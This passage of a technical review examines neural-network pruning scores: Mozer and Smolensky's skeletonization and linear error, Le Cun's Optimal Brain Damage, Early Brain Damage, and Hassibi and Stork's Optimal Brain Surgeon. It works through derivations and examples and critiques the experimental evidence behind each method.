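∂E/∂αᵢ = −Σⱼ δⱼ wⱼᵢ oᵢ

Multiplying each weight's derivative by the weight and adding the results gives the gate's derivative. The weights are the same for every pattern, so the relation also holds for the whole training set:

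∂E/∂αᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼᵢ ∂E/∂wⱼᵢ

At a minimum of E, every ∂E/∂wⱼᵢ is zero, so the right-hand side, and therefore ρ̂ᵢ, is zero for every input and hidden unit. A gate scales all of a unit's outgoing weights together. If no small change in the weights can lower the error, scaling them slightly can't change it to first order.

If the earlier linear unit with two inputs were fully trained, removing the first input would raise the error by 4 and removing the second would raise it by 0.5, but the first-order estimate would be zero for both.

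*Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues, 2020) proves the identity as part of a more general result about scores that multiply a weight by its derivative, and names skeletonization's score as one of these. The identity for outgoing weights holds for any squashing function and at any stage of training. To first order, the relevance of a unit is therefore the sum of the estimates for deleting its outgoing weights one at a time, with no term for interactions between them.

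Weight decay changes the result in an instructive way. Suppose training minimizes E + ½λΣw², where λ sets the strength of the decay. At the minimum, ∂E/∂w is −λw instead of zero. Substituting this into the identity gives:

ρ̂ᵢ = λ Σⱼ wⱼᵢ²

The scores no longer vanish, but they now rank the units by the sum of their squared outgoing weights. Computing them with the training error would therefore use a backward pass to produce the weight-magnitude score that the method was supposed to replace.

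The first-order term still vanishes in larger models. *Frustratingly Easy Task-aware Pruning for Large Language Models* (2025) drops it on the grounds that the gradient of a well-trained model is close to zero, and scores weights by second derivatives. *CoCurve* (2026), a method for removing whole units from language models, uses a loss that measures how far the trimmed model's predicted probabilities diverge from those of the full model. This divergence is zero when nothing is removed and can't be negative, so the full model is always at a minimum and the first derivative there is exactly zero, whether or not training has converged. The first derivative therefore contains no information about any unit, and *CoCurve* also uses curvature instead.

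### The linear error

Mozer and Smolensky kept the first derivative and changed the error. They trained with the squared error as usual, but measured relevance with the sum of absolute misses, which they called the linear error:

E = Σ |t − o|

The slope of |t − o| with respect to the output is 1 or −1, however close the output is to the target. The linear error also does not generally have zero slope at a minimum of the squared error, so the argument from the identity no longer applies. In the table above, the linear-error estimates are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, which equal the true increases in linear error and rank the three units correctly.

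The change requires a second backward pass. Both passes start from the output units, but the second uses only the sign of each unit's error, while ordinary training also uses its size. The error signals then propagate back through the network by the same rules, and ρ̂ is computed from the second pass's signals.

At the exact minimum of the two-input example, both outputs are on target, where |t − o| has a corner and no single slope. But closing a gate slightly moves the outputs off target, and the slope in that direction gives 4 for the first input and 1 for the second, which are again the true increases in linear error. The corner mattered little in Mozer and Smolensky's simulations because their targets were −1 or 1, the ends of the activity range, which a squashed output approaches without reaching.

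These targets also prevented a failure in which the effects on different patterns cancel. Consider a linear output with one input that is always 1, and two patterns with targets of 1.5 and 2.5. Training with the squared error gives a weight of 2, so the output is too high by 0.5 on one pattern and too low by 0.5 on the other. Turning the gate down slightly improves the first pattern as much as it harms the second, so the linear-error estimate is zero, but removing the input raises the linear error from 1 to 4. An output can't overshoot a target at the end of its range, so this cancellation doesn't arise there. The linear error is therefore a good remedy for on/off tasks but not, in general, for networks that predict quantities.

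Saturation still distorts the estimate when the linear error is used. Suppose an output unit with activities from −1 to 1 has a target of 1 and a net input of 4, all of it from one hidden unit. The output is 0.964. Removing the hidden unit brings the output to 0 and raises the linear error by 0.964, but the derivative estimate is only 0.14, because the squashing function is nearly flat at a net input of 4. With the squared error, the estimate would be 0.010 and the true effect almost 1. The estimate is therefore too low by a factor of about seven with the linear error, compared with about a hundred with the squared error. If all outputs are about equally close to their targets when training stops, the factor is similar across patterns, and the estimates may still rank the units correctly.

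In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) later found a different way to keep the first derivative. They scored whole feature maps in image-recognition networks, where each map is the output of one filter applied across the image. They point out that the first-order term averages to zero after training but varies around zero from example to example, so they take its absolute value for each example before averaging. If the values follow a normal distribution, the result is about 0.8 times their standard deviation. They also report that pruning by absolute changes in the loss gave better accuracy than pruning by signed changes.

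This score depends heavily on how badly the network fits the examples, so it doesn't measure the effect of removal. In the example with one input, the squared-error score for each pattern is the weight times the miss. Targets of 1 and 3 give an average absolute score of 2, targets of 1.5 and 2.5 give 1, and two targets of 2 give 0. Yet removing the input raises the squared error (with the factor of ½) by 4 in all three cases. This is less of a problem for ranking units within one network, since their scores all use the same misses. But a unit that matters mainly on well-fitted examples will still score too low, which is close to the original complaint about the squared error.

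Mozer and Smolensky also had to deal with noise. The derivative fluctuated strongly from one moment of training to the next, so they used a running average, which they said gave better results:

ρ̂(new) = 0.8 × ρ̂(old) + 0.2 × (latest value of −∂E/∂α)

A reading's influence on the average halves after about three further updates and falls to about a tenth after ten. Because the weights keep changing while the readings are taken, the average combines readings from slightly different networks.

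### Tasks with known answers

The first tests used problems where it was clear in advance which units should matter. In one of them, the cue salience task described earlier, the network had inputs A to D but needed only A. The exact relevance of A was 5.36, and the estimate was 0.46. The estimates for B, C and D were −0.03, 0.01 and −0.02, and their exact relevances were also close to zero.

The estimate picks out A as clearly as the exact measurement does, but it is about twelve times too small. Saturation would produce such an underestimate, since the signal from A passes through two squashing functions. The estimate does not fully preserve the order of the other inputs. B has the lowest estimate, though its exact relevance is slightly higher than D's. These inaccuracies hardly matter for trimming, since all three of the other inputs could be removed. They would matter to someone who used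 ρ̂ to predict the increase in error, or who removed units whenever ρ̂ fell below a fixed threshold, which is how Reed and Marks describe the procedure in their textbook. Such a threshold has to be found by trial and error.

The second task was a rule with an exception. The output should be on when inputs A and B are both on, regardless of C and D, and also when all four inputs are off. With two hidden units, training produced one unit for the rule and one for the exception. Mozer and Smolensky count the rule unit as accounting for fifteen of the sixteen cases. Over 100 runs, the mean ρ̂ was 1.49 for the rule unit (standard error 0.003) and 0.17 for the exception unit (standard error 0.005).

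The squared error reversed the order, giving scores of 0.029 for the rule unit and 0.033 for the exception unit. Networks always learned the exception last, so when training stopped, the output missed its target by more on that pattern than on the others. For a single output, the squared-error slope on each pattern is the linear-error slope multiplied by twice the miss. Comparing the two pairs of scores suggests that the misses behind the exception unit's score were about ten times as large as those behind the rule unit's, which was enough for the one exception pattern to outweigh the other fifteen.

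This result supports the argument for the linear error, because it shows the predicted reversal in a trained network. It is weaker evidence that the estimates of 1.49 and 0.17 are accurate. The paper doesn't report the measured effect of removing either unit, so the only check is that the estimates agree with what a person would say about the task. Removing the exception unit would leave a network that follows one simple rule and gets 15 of 16 cases right.

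In the third task, a network had to distinguish eastbound trains from westbound ones in a set of drawings, using seven features such as the length of a car or the colour of its wheels. Either of two pairs of features was enough: a long car with a triangular load, or an open car with white wheels. Six of the seven features correlated partly with the answer, and a network with one hidden unit used nearly all of them. The researchers removed inputs until two were left, and in all 100 runs the remaining inputs were one of the sufficient pairs.

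Seven features make 21 possible pairs, so removing inputs at random would have succeeded 2 times in 21, or 9.5%. A more demanding comparison is with the other scoring procedures that Mozer and Smolensky tried, which succeeded in 50% to 90% of runs, though the paper doesn't describe them. The task is harder than it looks because either pair is sufficient, and a method that removed one feature from each would leave neither complete. Retraining the network after each removal helps, because the network then comes to rely on the pair that is still complete, and the next round of scores reflects this.

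### Starting large and trimming down

The other two experiments tested whether trimming helps a network learn. Mozer and Smolensky trained the network until every output was within a set margin of its target, computed ρ̂, removed the unit with the smallest value, and repeated these steps a preset number of times. They suggest that a sudden rise in the smallest remaining ρ̂ might show when to stop, but they did not try this.

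The first of these experiments used a multiplexor, a circuit in which two control inputs determine which of four data inputs the output should copy. It compared networks that had four hidden units from the beginning with networks that started with eight and had four removed, over 100 runs of each. A run failed if the network did not reach the criterion within 1,000 epochs (passes through the training set).

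| | Failed runs | Median epochs to criterion, first network | Median epochs in total, four hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four hidden units throughout | 17% | 52 | 52 |
| Eight trimmed to four | 0% | 25 | 45 |

The gain in reliability is clear, but the gain in speed is doubtful because an epoch with eight hidden units takes about twice as much arithmetic as an epoch with four. The first 25 epochs alone therefore amount to about 50 epochs of the small network, not counting the second backward pass for relevance.

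The last experiment used random mappings. Each of ten training sets paired 20 random 20-element inputs with random two-element outputs, and there were 100 runs on each set. Networks that started with two hidden units failed in 17% of runs, and networks that shrank from six hidden units to two failed in 8.3%. Total training time was comparable.

Trimming did better on nine of the ten sets but worse on the fifth, where it failed in 55% of runs against 38%. That set accounts for about two thirds of all the failures after trimming, and without it the rates would be 3.1% and 14.7%. The median six-unit network on this set still reached the criterion in 35 epochs, so in at least some of the failed runs the network had learned the mapping and then lost it when units were removed. This can happen if the two remaining units encode the inputs in a way that retraining can't turn into a two-unit solution,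 and a score that considers one unit at a time can't detect this.

These two experiments are good evidence for starting with spare units. They are much weaker evidence for using ρ̂ to choose which units to remove, because Mozer and Smolensky did not compare it with removing hidden units at random, or by the size of their weights, and retraining in the same way. Random removal might have done nearly as well if the benefit came mostly from the early training with spare units. The experiments also don't test generalization, which is one of the reasons for trimming. Random mappings have no regularity that could carry over to new cases, and the multiplexor results cover only how often and how fast the networks learned the training set.

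### Units that no one missed

Mozer and Smolensky were surprised by how easily networks recovered from the removal of a hidden unit. In their simulations, performance often stayed within the criterion even without further training. They concluded that the network did not seem to spread its solution over all the hidden units, contrary to the conventional view they cite, that a network with too many hidden units will use all of them to memorize the training set. They also concluded that there was usually "an easy path" from a solution with many units to one with fewer.

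The criterion allowed a margin around the target, so a removal could do some damage without counting as a failure. The removed units also had the lowest scores, so the harmless removals provide little evidence about the other units. They do suggest that ρ̂ was often accurate for the lowest-ranked units, which are the ones trimming depends on.

The network may also have spread its solution over duplicate units, so that once one is removed, removing another can do serious damage. Recomputing the scores after every removal guards against this. Sharma, Wolfe and Raj (2017) revisited this problem in *The Incredible Shrinking Neural Network*, using small digit-recognition networks, and found that performance began to drop immediately when they removed units in the order of a single initial ranking.

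Rescoring also matters when units in different layers compete for removal. Many later networks use units whose output is proportional to their input, or zero if the input is negative. If such a network has no biases, scaling all the activities in any hidden layer by a common factor scales the output by the same factor. The first-order relevances in every hidden layer therefore have the same total, so the average score in a layer of 100 units is a tenth of that in a layer of 10. Tanaka and colleagues found the corresponding pattern for weights in an untrained image-recognition network. Gradient-based methods that scored all the weights only once and removed a large share of them could delete the entire largest layer, making the network untrainable. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* ranks units only against others of the same type in the same layer. Mozer and Smolensky trimmed either inputs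 or hidden units, one at a time, and recomputed ρ̂ before each cut.

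## The second derivative as an estimate: Optimal Brain Damage

At a minimum of the training error, every first derivative is zero, so estimating the effect of deleting a parameter requires the second-order term of the Taylor expansion. Le Cun and colleagues built Optimal Brain Damage on that term. They scored each adjustable parameter by its saliency, the change in training error that deleting it would cause. In most networks each parameter is a single weight, but in their digit network one parameter could set the weights of hundreds of connections.

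### From the expansion to the saliency

The expansion of ΔE has a gradient term, diagonal terms, off-diagonal terms and higher-order terms. Le Cun and colleagues kept only the diagonal terms by making three assumptions, each of which removes one of the other kinds of term.

The "extremal" assumption is that training has converged before parameters are deleted. The network is then at a local minimum, so the gradient term is zero. No hᵢᵢ can be negative at a minimum, so the estimated change in error from a deletion is never negative.

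The "diagonal" assumption is that deleting several parameters raises the error by the sum of the increases each deletion would cause alone. This discards the off-diagonal terms, which makes no difference to the estimate when only one parameter is deleted, because each of those terms multiplies the changes in two different parameters and at least one of those changes is zero.

The "quadratic" assumption treats the error surface as nearly quadratic between a parameter's trained value and zero, so the higher-order terms can be dropped. It is least reliable for large weights that feed into squashing functions. In the earlier example of a logistic unit with a weight of 2, the true effect was more than three times the second-order prediction.

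With these three terms gone, the expansion reduces to ΔE ≈ ½ Σₖ hₖₖ Δuₖ². Deleting parameter k moves it from uₖ to zero, so its saliency is:

sₖ = hₖₖ uₖ² / 2

For the linear unit with two inputs, fully trained to weights of 2 and 1, the curvatures are 2 and 1. The saliencies are therefore 4 and 0.5, which match the true effects of removing each weight alone. Removing both weights raises the error by 6.5, but the saliencies add up to only 4.5 because they omit the off-diagonal term, which contributes the other 2.

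If every parameter had the same curvature, ranking by saliency would be the same as ranking by magnitude. But a parameter of 0.5 with a curvature of 8 has a saliency of 1, while a parameter of 2 with a curvature of 0.1 has a saliency of only 0.2. Saliency also doesn't depend on the units of the inputs. Recording a length in centimetres instead of metres makes the input 100 times larger, so the network needs a weight 100 times smaller to compute the same function. The curvature along that weight is then 10,000 times larger, which leaves the saliency unchanged. Ranking by magnitude, however, would move the weight towards the top of the list for deletion.

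### Passing curvature backward

The formula needs one second derivative per parameter. Le Cun and colleagues compute them with a backward pass that closely resembles ordinary backpropagation. Write κⱼ for ∂²E/∂netⱼ², the curvature of the error with respect to a unit's net input. For one pattern, with the error as half the squared miss, an output unit has:

κⱼ = f′(netⱼ)² − (tⱼ − oⱼ) f″(netⱼ)

Here f″ is the second derivative of the squashing function. A hidden unit gets its curvature from the units k that it feeds:

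κⱼ = f′(netⱼ)² Σₖ wₖⱼ² κₖ − f″(netⱼ) Σₖ δₖ wₖⱼ

The second derivative for the weight from unit i to unit j is then κⱼoᵢ², and its average over the training patterns is the weight's diagonal entry in the Hessian. Le Cun and colleagues leave out the factor of ½ in the error, so their values are twice as large. The δₖ are the error signals from the ordinary backward pass. The pass for κ goes through the same connections again with squared weights, so the whole calculation takes about as long as computing a gradient.

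In some cases one can drop the terms with f″, which guarantees that no estimated curvature is negative. For a network with one output, the exact second derivatives without these terms give a simple expression for the saliency of a weight w:

s = ½ Σ (w ∂o/∂w)², summed over the patterns

Apart from its sign, the product w ∂o/∂w is a first-order prediction of how much the output would change if the weight were set to zero. The formula does not contain the target, so saliency here measures the size of the output change and counts any change as harm, which is reasonable when the outputs are close to their targets. Squaring the change on each pattern also prevents changes on different patterns from cancelling. In the earlier case with targets of 1.5 and 2.5, such cancelling made the linear-error estimate zero, but the saliency is 4, the true increase in squared error.

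The backward pass for κ is itself an approximation. Elsayed, Farrahi and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Scalable Hessian Diagonal Approximations for Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, write out the exact rule, which needs the second derivatives for every pair of units in the layer above. The computation this takes grows with the square of the layer's width. The approximate rule keeps each unit's own second derivative and ignores those for pairs of different units.

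One of the objections to judging a unit by its outgoing weights also applies here. Suppose all units are linear, a hidden unit feeds two others with weights of 1 and −1, and both of those feed the output with a weight of 1. The two effects cancel, so the hidden unit has no influence on the output and its true curvature is 0. The approximate rule squares the weights, which removes their signs, and gives 1 + 1 = 2. If both of the hidden unit's outgoing weights were 1, the true curvature would be 4, but the rule would still give 2. Skeletonization's first derivative handles the cancelling case correctly.

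The importance of the missing pairs depends on the network. Elsayed and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers of 128 units on images of handwritten characters. For each layer, they calculated the ratio of the size of the diagonal to the size of the full matrix of second derivatives. This ratio is 1 for a purely diagonal matrix and 0.09 for a random matrix of that size. It was between 0.89 and 0.94 before training, and 0.75, 0.54, 0.81 and 0.98 afterward, from the first hidden layer to the last. They consider all of these matrices diagonally dominant, but a ratio of 0.54 means that the diagonal accounts for only 29% of the sum of squared entries. Optimal Brain Damage computes its second derivatives after training, when the diagonal approximation was worse than before training in three of this network's four hidden layers.

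The method still compares well with the alternatives. On smaller networks, Elsayed and colleagues found that a refined version, which uses exact values at the output layer, came closer to the exact diagonal than every other method they tried, including random-sampling methods with 50 samples. With a squared error and separate output units, the formula above is already exact at that layer, so Le Cun and colleagues lost no accuracy there.

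### The recipe

The procedure of Le Cun and colleagues has six steps:

1. Choose a reasonable architecture.
2. Train the network until it reaches a reasonable solution.
3. Compute the second derivative hₖₖ for every parameter.
4. Compute the saliencies sₖ = hₖₖuₖ²/2.
5. Sort the parameters by saliency and delete some of those with low values.
6. Go back to step 2.

Deleting a parameter means setting it to zero and keeping it there. Le Cun and colleagues mention that one could instead shrink low-saliency parameters, or let deleted parameters adapt again.

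The recipe is vague at two points. Step 2 requires only a reasonable solution, although the formula assumes a minimum. Step 5 doesn't specify how many parameters to delete. Deleting only a few at a time keeps the neglected interactions small but takes more rounds of retraining. Prechelt (1996) called this choice an open problem for Optimal Brain Damage and similar methods of the time, and proposed a method that sets the number automatically from the state of the weights and the loss of generalization during training.

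### Pruning the digit network

Le Cun and colleagues tested the method on a network for reading handwritten digits. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, by Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, describes its design. The network takes a 16-by-16 image and has four hidden layers and ten output units, one per digit. The first hidden layer has four maps of 576 units each. Each unit in a map takes input from a different 5-by-5 patch of the image, but all use the same 26 parameters, so the map detects one feature wherever it occurs. Through such sharing, 2,578 parameters control the network's 98,442 connections.

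Training took 30 passes through the data, about three days on a workstation of the period, so one pass took up to 2.4 hours. If running the data forward without learning took a third of that, deleting each parameter in turn to test it would have taken about 86 days. The trained network misclassified 1.1% of the training digits and 3.4% of the test digits.

*Optimal Brain Damage* reports about 9,300 training examples and 3,350 test examples. The paper on the network's design lists 9,298 handwritten and 3,349 printed digits, with a training set of 9,840 digits that includes both kinds. The figures in *Optimal Brain Damage* are therefore probably rounded counts of handwritten and printed digits rather than the sizes of the training and test sets.

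Le Cun and colleagues compute the curvature for a shared parameter by summing the second derivatives of all the connections it controls. This omits the interactions among those connections, which all change together when the parameter does. For example, if one parameter sets the weights of two connections from inputs of 1 to a linear output, the sum gives a curvature of 2, but the true value is 4. A parameter in the first hidden layer controls 576 connections, so the omitted interactions could be large, though some will cancel.

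This problem does not affect most of the network's parameters. The output layer is fully connected to the last hidden layer, which has 192 units, and these connections and the output biases account for 1,930 parameters, about three quarters of the total. None of them are shared, and the backward pass computes their second derivatives exactly as long as it keeps the f″ terms. The experiment was therefore an easier test of the second derivatives from the backward pass than a network with several wide, fully connected hidden layers would have been.

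Le Cun and colleagues found that deleting parameters in order of saliency raised training error significantly less than deleting them in order of magnitude. Deleting parameters at random raised the error so much that the curve did not fit on the same plot, whose logarithmic vertical scale covered a factor of about 60.

The comparison with magnitude is more important than the one with random deletion, which is a weak baseline. Part of saliency's advantage over magnitude may come from weight sharing. A parameter that acts at 576 places in the image will usually matter more than an equally large weight on one connection. Unlike magnitude, saliency reflects this because it sums over all the connections that share a parameter. A simple correction to magnitude for the number of connections might have narrowed the gap.

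They then compared the actual training error with the error predicted by adding up the saliencies of the deleted parameters. The two agreed well up to about 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters. Beyond that the actual error rose faster than predicted. Le Cun and colleagues give two reasons:

- The off-diagonal terms become disproportionately important as deletions accumulate. Among 800 deleted parameters there are 319,600 pairs, and among 1,600 there are almost 1.3 million, so doubling the number of deletions quadruples the number of neglected interactions.
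- Deletion in order of saliency reaches the larger parameters later, and for these the higher-order terms matter more.

The agreement up to 800 deletions is good evidence that the three assumptions jointly hold for the least important parameters. It is weaker evidence about single parameters, because errors in individual saliencies can cancel in a sum of hundreds. The plot also shows the error on a logarithmic scale, so a 25% discrepancy moves a curve by only about an eighteenth of the plotted range.

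Retraining made it possible to remove considerably more parameters, with performance on both the training and test sets staying almost the same until about 1,500 (60%) were gone. Long before that point, the saliencies had stopped predicting the network's error without retraining, so the remaining parameters must have compensated for much of the damage.

Le Cun and colleagues show results after retraining only for deletion by saliency. Deletion by magnitude did worse without retraining, but retraining might have repaired that damage too, so the experiment doesn't show how much using saliency improved the final network. They open the paper by promising better generalization, but the test error stayed nearly constant. That result does mean that more than half the parameters were unnecessary for the task, in a network they considered state of the art.

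### Cutting out a layer

Le Cun and colleagues had already used Optimal Brain Damage to produce the network with 2,578 parameters. They started from an earlier digit network with about 10,000 parameters and charted the saliency of every parameter. To their surprise, several large groups of parameters turned out to be expendable, so they removed the entire second-to-last layer. Its 30 units each took input from all 192 units in the layer below, so it accounted for more than half of the parameters.

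Removing the layer halved the number of parameters. The mean squared error increased tenfold on the training set and by 50% on new examples, but the network misclassified a smaller proportion of test digits. Classification can improve while the squared error rises because a digit counts as correctly classified if the right output unit is the most active, however far the outputs are from their targets of 1 and −1. For example, an output of 0.3 for the right digit and −0.3 for all the others gives the correct answer with a squared error of 0.49 on every unit.

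This was an early case of people using saliencies to understand a network. The charts showed which parts were expendable, but a person had to notice that these parts formed a layer and decide that the network could do without it. An automatic procedure that deleted parameters one by one would have had no basis for removing the layer as a whole. Le Cun and colleagues made other changes of this kind. Together, these changes reduced the number of parameters by a factor of four before the automatic deletions began.

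The result is a limited explanation of the network, though. Saliency charts can suggest that a layer is unnecessary without showing what it computes. And since saliency estimates the change in training error, a tenfold increase would normally mark the layer as important and worth keeping. The reason to remove it was the classification error, which Optimal Brain Damage doesn't estimate.

### Networks that stop before the minimum

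Of the three assumptions, the extremal one conflicts most directly with how people train networks. They often use early stopping, which ends training when the error on held-out validation data begins to rise. At that point the training error is still falling, so its gradient isn't zero.

Even people who try to train a network to the minimum may not reach it. In *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, Hassibi, Stork and colleagues found that training a network with 64 weights to the exact minimum on an artificial classification problem took prohibitively long. When they pruned the network with Optimal Brain Damage and retrained it for 60 epochs after each deletion, the training error after the first few deletions was lower than before pruning, evidently because the retraining had continued the unfinished training.

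Hassibi and colleagues also pruned the same network from the point where its test error had been lowest. Optimal Brain Damage didn't consistently reduce the test error further. They suggest that retraining makes the network fit the noise in the training set again. The result comes from one noisy problem and from a comparison with their own method, but it does cast doubt on combining early stopping with repeated retraining.

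Tresp, Neuneier and Zimmermann (1996), in *Early Brain Damage*, corrected the estimate itself. They kept the diagonal and quadratic assumptions and dropped the extremal one. For a single weight w, with slope g = ∂E/∂w and curvature h = ∂²E/∂w², they define three quantities:

A = ½ h w²

B = −g w

C = g² / (2h)

A is the ordinary saliency at the weight's current value. B is the gradient term that Optimal Brain Damage drops under its extremal assumption, so A + B estimates the increase in error from deleting the weight now. C estimates how much the error would still fall if training continued until this weight reached its best value, w*. A + B + C is therefore the error with the weight at zero minus the error with it at w*, which equals ½hw*², the saliency that Optimal Brain Damage would have given after convergence.

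If E = (w − 1)² and training stops at w = 0.6, the slope is −0.8 and the curvature is 2, so A = 0.36, B = 0.48 and C = 0.16. Deleting the weight raises the error from 0.16 to 1. This increase of 0.84 equals A + B, while Optimal Brain Damage predicts an increase of only 0.36. The caption of the diagram in *Early Brain Damage* reverses the sign by defining A + B as the present error minus the error at zero, which would be −0.84. The main text correctly describes A + B as an increase.

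The correction can change the ranking of weights as well as their scores. The following cases all use E = (w − w*)²:

| Present weight | Best value | A | B | C | Increase if deleted now (A + B) | Increase if deleted after convergence (A + B + C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 | −0.40 | 0.16 | −0.15 | 0.01 |
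| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The weight at 0.5 is a better choice for deletion than the one at 0.1, because it is shrinking towards 0.1 and deleting it would lower the error at once. Ranking the active weights by A alone would instead select the one at 0.1, which has barely begun to grow towards a useful value. The last row shows a weight that has already been deleted. Its C of 0.25 is the estimated gain from letting it adapt again, and Tresp and colleagues propose restoring deleted weights whose C is large.

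In the terms used here, A + B is the estimate of the removal effect, because it describes the network as it stands. The full sum, A + B + C, describes the network after further training that has not been done. Tresp and colleagues prefer the full sum for pruning because it reflects a weight's potential. One objection is that C raises a weight's estimated relevance for the training error it would remove in the last part of training. That part tends to fit noise, which is why early stopping is useful. C also divides by the curvature, so a small error in a curvature near zero can change C greatly.

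Both g and h are easy to obtain. The usual backward passes compute them, and Tresp and colleagues also describe a way to estimate them from the weight updates during training, building on work by Finnoff, Hergert and Zimmermann. When the network updates its weights after every pattern, the average update is proportional to the gradient, and a weight's updates fluctuate more if the curvature is high. The estimate works only while the network still makes errors, and its derivation relies on a distributional assumption that Tresp and colleagues say typically fails.

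They compared the three scores on breast cancer diagnosis, diabetes diagnosis and Boston house prices. Each data set had between 506 and 768 cases, split equally into training, validation and test sets. They trained a network until the validation error began to rise, used one of the scores to choose half of all its weights to delete, and retrained the network until the validation error rose again. The table gives the mean squared error on the test set, averaged over five divisions of the data.

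| | Breast cancer | Diabetes | Boston housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.0340 | 0.1625 | 0.2283 |
| Pruned by A (Optimal Brain Damage) | 0.0328 | 0.1652 | 0.2275 |
| Pruned by A + B | 0.0331 | 0.1657 | 0.2178 |
| Pruned by A + B + C (Early Brain Damage) | 0.0326 | 0.1647 | 0.2160 |

Early Brain Damage had the lowest error of the three scores on every data set. If the scores were equally good, this would happen by chance about one time in 27. Its advantage over Optimal Brain Damage was 5% on house prices, but only 0.6% on breast cancer and 0.3% on diabetes, and the paper doesn't report how much the results varied between divisions. On the diabetes data, pruning by any of the scores made the network slightly worse.

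A + B should predict the immediate effect of a deletion better than A does, yet it gave the worst pruned network on two of the three data sets. The differences are too small to support a firm conclusion, but they make sense because the test compares networks after retraining, when how well a network can do without the deleted weights matters more than how much the error rose at first. Tresp and colleagues say that they care more about the ranking of the weights than about the exact size of the increase in error. They conclude that the improvement "is not dramatic" and that the rankings from Optimal Brain Damage are also reasonable.

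The algebra suggests why a score that is wrong by more than half can still rank weights well. If a weight has covered a fraction c of the distance from zero to its best value, A is c² times its saliency after convergence, so a weight that is 60% of the way there gets 36% of its final score. When all weights have covered about the same fraction, all the scores shrink by the same factor and the ranking doesn't change. But under gradient descent, weights with high curvature approach their best values faster, so stopping early lowers the scores of low-curvature weights the most. Optimal Brain Damage is therefore most likely to delete a weight by mistake when that weight has low curvature and still has far to grow.

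## Joint removal and compensation: Optimal Brain Surgeon

Optimal Brain Damage predicts the cost of deleting many weights by adding up their separate saliencies. The sum can be badly wrong even when every saliency in it is exact. Suppose a network's output is w₁ + w₂ and its target is 1:

E = ½(1 − w₁ − w₂)²

Training has stopped at w₁ = w₂ = 0.5, where the error is zero. Deleting either weight alone leaves an output of 0.5 and raises the error to 0.125. Deleting both leaves an output of 0 and raises the error to 0.5, twice the sum of the separate effects. The first deletion adds 0.125 to the error and the second adds 0.375, because a squared error grows faster the further the output is from its target.

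Every second derivative of this error is 1, including h₁₂. When both weights are deleted, the diagonal terms of the Taylor expansion sum to 0.25, and the off-diagonal term h₁₂Δw₁Δw₂ adds another 0.25. The off-diagonal term can also be negative. If the output is w₁ − w₂, the target is 0 and both weights are 1, deleting either weight alone raises the error by 0.5, but deleting both leaves it unchanged.

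Interactions between weights matter even when only one weight is removed. In the first example, deleting w₁ raises the error by 0.125 if w₂ stays fixed, but w₂ can then rise to 1 and bring the error back to zero. Gorodkin, Hansen and colleagues (1997), in *Universal Distribution of Saliencies for Pruning in Layered Neural Networks*, leave out the off-diagonal terms on the assumption that each step removes only one weight. This is correct for the immediate effect of a deletion, but their procedure retrains the network after each one, and the off-diagonal terms then determine how much of the added error the other weights can offset.

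### The least damaging way to delete a weight

*Second order derivatives for network pruning* (Hassibi and Stork, 1992) introduced Optimal Brain Surgeon, a method that uses these terms. It still assumes that the network is at a minimum and that the error is nearly quadratic, but it drops the diagonal assumption. For each candidate weight, the method calculates how to adjust all the other weights to best compensate for its removal, and scores the weight by the increase in error that remains.

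Write w for the list of all weights, δw for the change in them, and H for the full Hessian. Let e_q be a list with 1 in position q and 0 everywhere else. At a minimum, the predicted increase in error is ½ δwᵀHδw. Deleting weight q means changing it by −w_q, which gives the constraint e_qᵀδw + w_q = 0. To find the smallest increase that satisfies the constraint, Hassibi and Stork use a Lagrange multiplier λ and look for the point where this expression has zero slope:

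½ δwᵀHδw + λ(e_qᵀδw + w_q)

Setting the derivative with respect to δw to zero gives δw = −λH⁻¹e_q, where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. Substituting this into the constraint gives λ = w_q/[H⁻¹]_qq. The best change in the weights and the resulting saliency are then:

δw = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) H⁻¹e_q

L_q = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

If the Hessian is diagonal, [H⁻¹]_qq is 1/h_qq, no other weight changes, and L_q is the saliency of Optimal Brain Damage.

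The linear unit with two inputs, fully trained to weights of 2 and 1, shows the difference. Its Hessian has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The saliencies are therefore 2 and 0.25, half of the 4 and 0.5 that Optimal Brain Damage gives. Deleting the second weight moves the first from 2 to 2.5, the value that retraining reached earlier. Deleting the first weight as well increases the error by another 6.25. The two increases add up to 6.5, the true effect of removing both.

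For a linear output, 1/[H⁻¹]_qq is the sum of squares left over after predicting input q from the other inputs with the best linear formula. In this network the first input is 1 on both patterns, and the second is 1 on one pattern and 0 on the other. The best prediction of the second input from the first is 0.5 each time, which leaves 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 of the original curvature of 1. If another input duplicates input q, the remainder and the saliency are both zero, however large the weight is. In a network with squashing functions, the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights take the place of the inputs.

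### What a weight does now and what the network can spare

The two saliencies estimate different quantities. Optimal Brain Damage estimates the removal effect with everything else frozen. Optimal Brain Surgeon estimates what the network still loses after the remaining weights have adapted as well as they can. For each of the two duplicate weights these are 0.125 and 0, and both figures are correct. (This compensation changes the weights, whereas self-repair leaves them fixed.)

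The second quantity is the right one for pruning. The update formula or retraining will adjust the remaining weights after the deletion, so damage that this adjustment can undo does not matter.

Interpretation usually calls for the saliency computed with the other weights held fixed. Each duplicate weight supplies half of the output, yet its adapted saliency is zero. Taking that zero to mean that the weight is idle would imply that nothing in the network produced the output. The adapted saliency is still useful for judging whether a weight supplies something that no combination of the others could replace, but it doesn't describe the weight's present role. Neither score divides the credit correctly here, since 0.125 for each weight accounts for only half of the effect of removing both.

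### Building the inverse one pattern at a time

Inverting a matrix with a row for every weight looks impractical. Hassibi and Stork avoid a direct inversion by using the form that the Hessian takes for a squared error. With one output and P training patterns, it is:

H = (1/P) Σ [XXᵀ − (t − o) ∂²o/∂w²]

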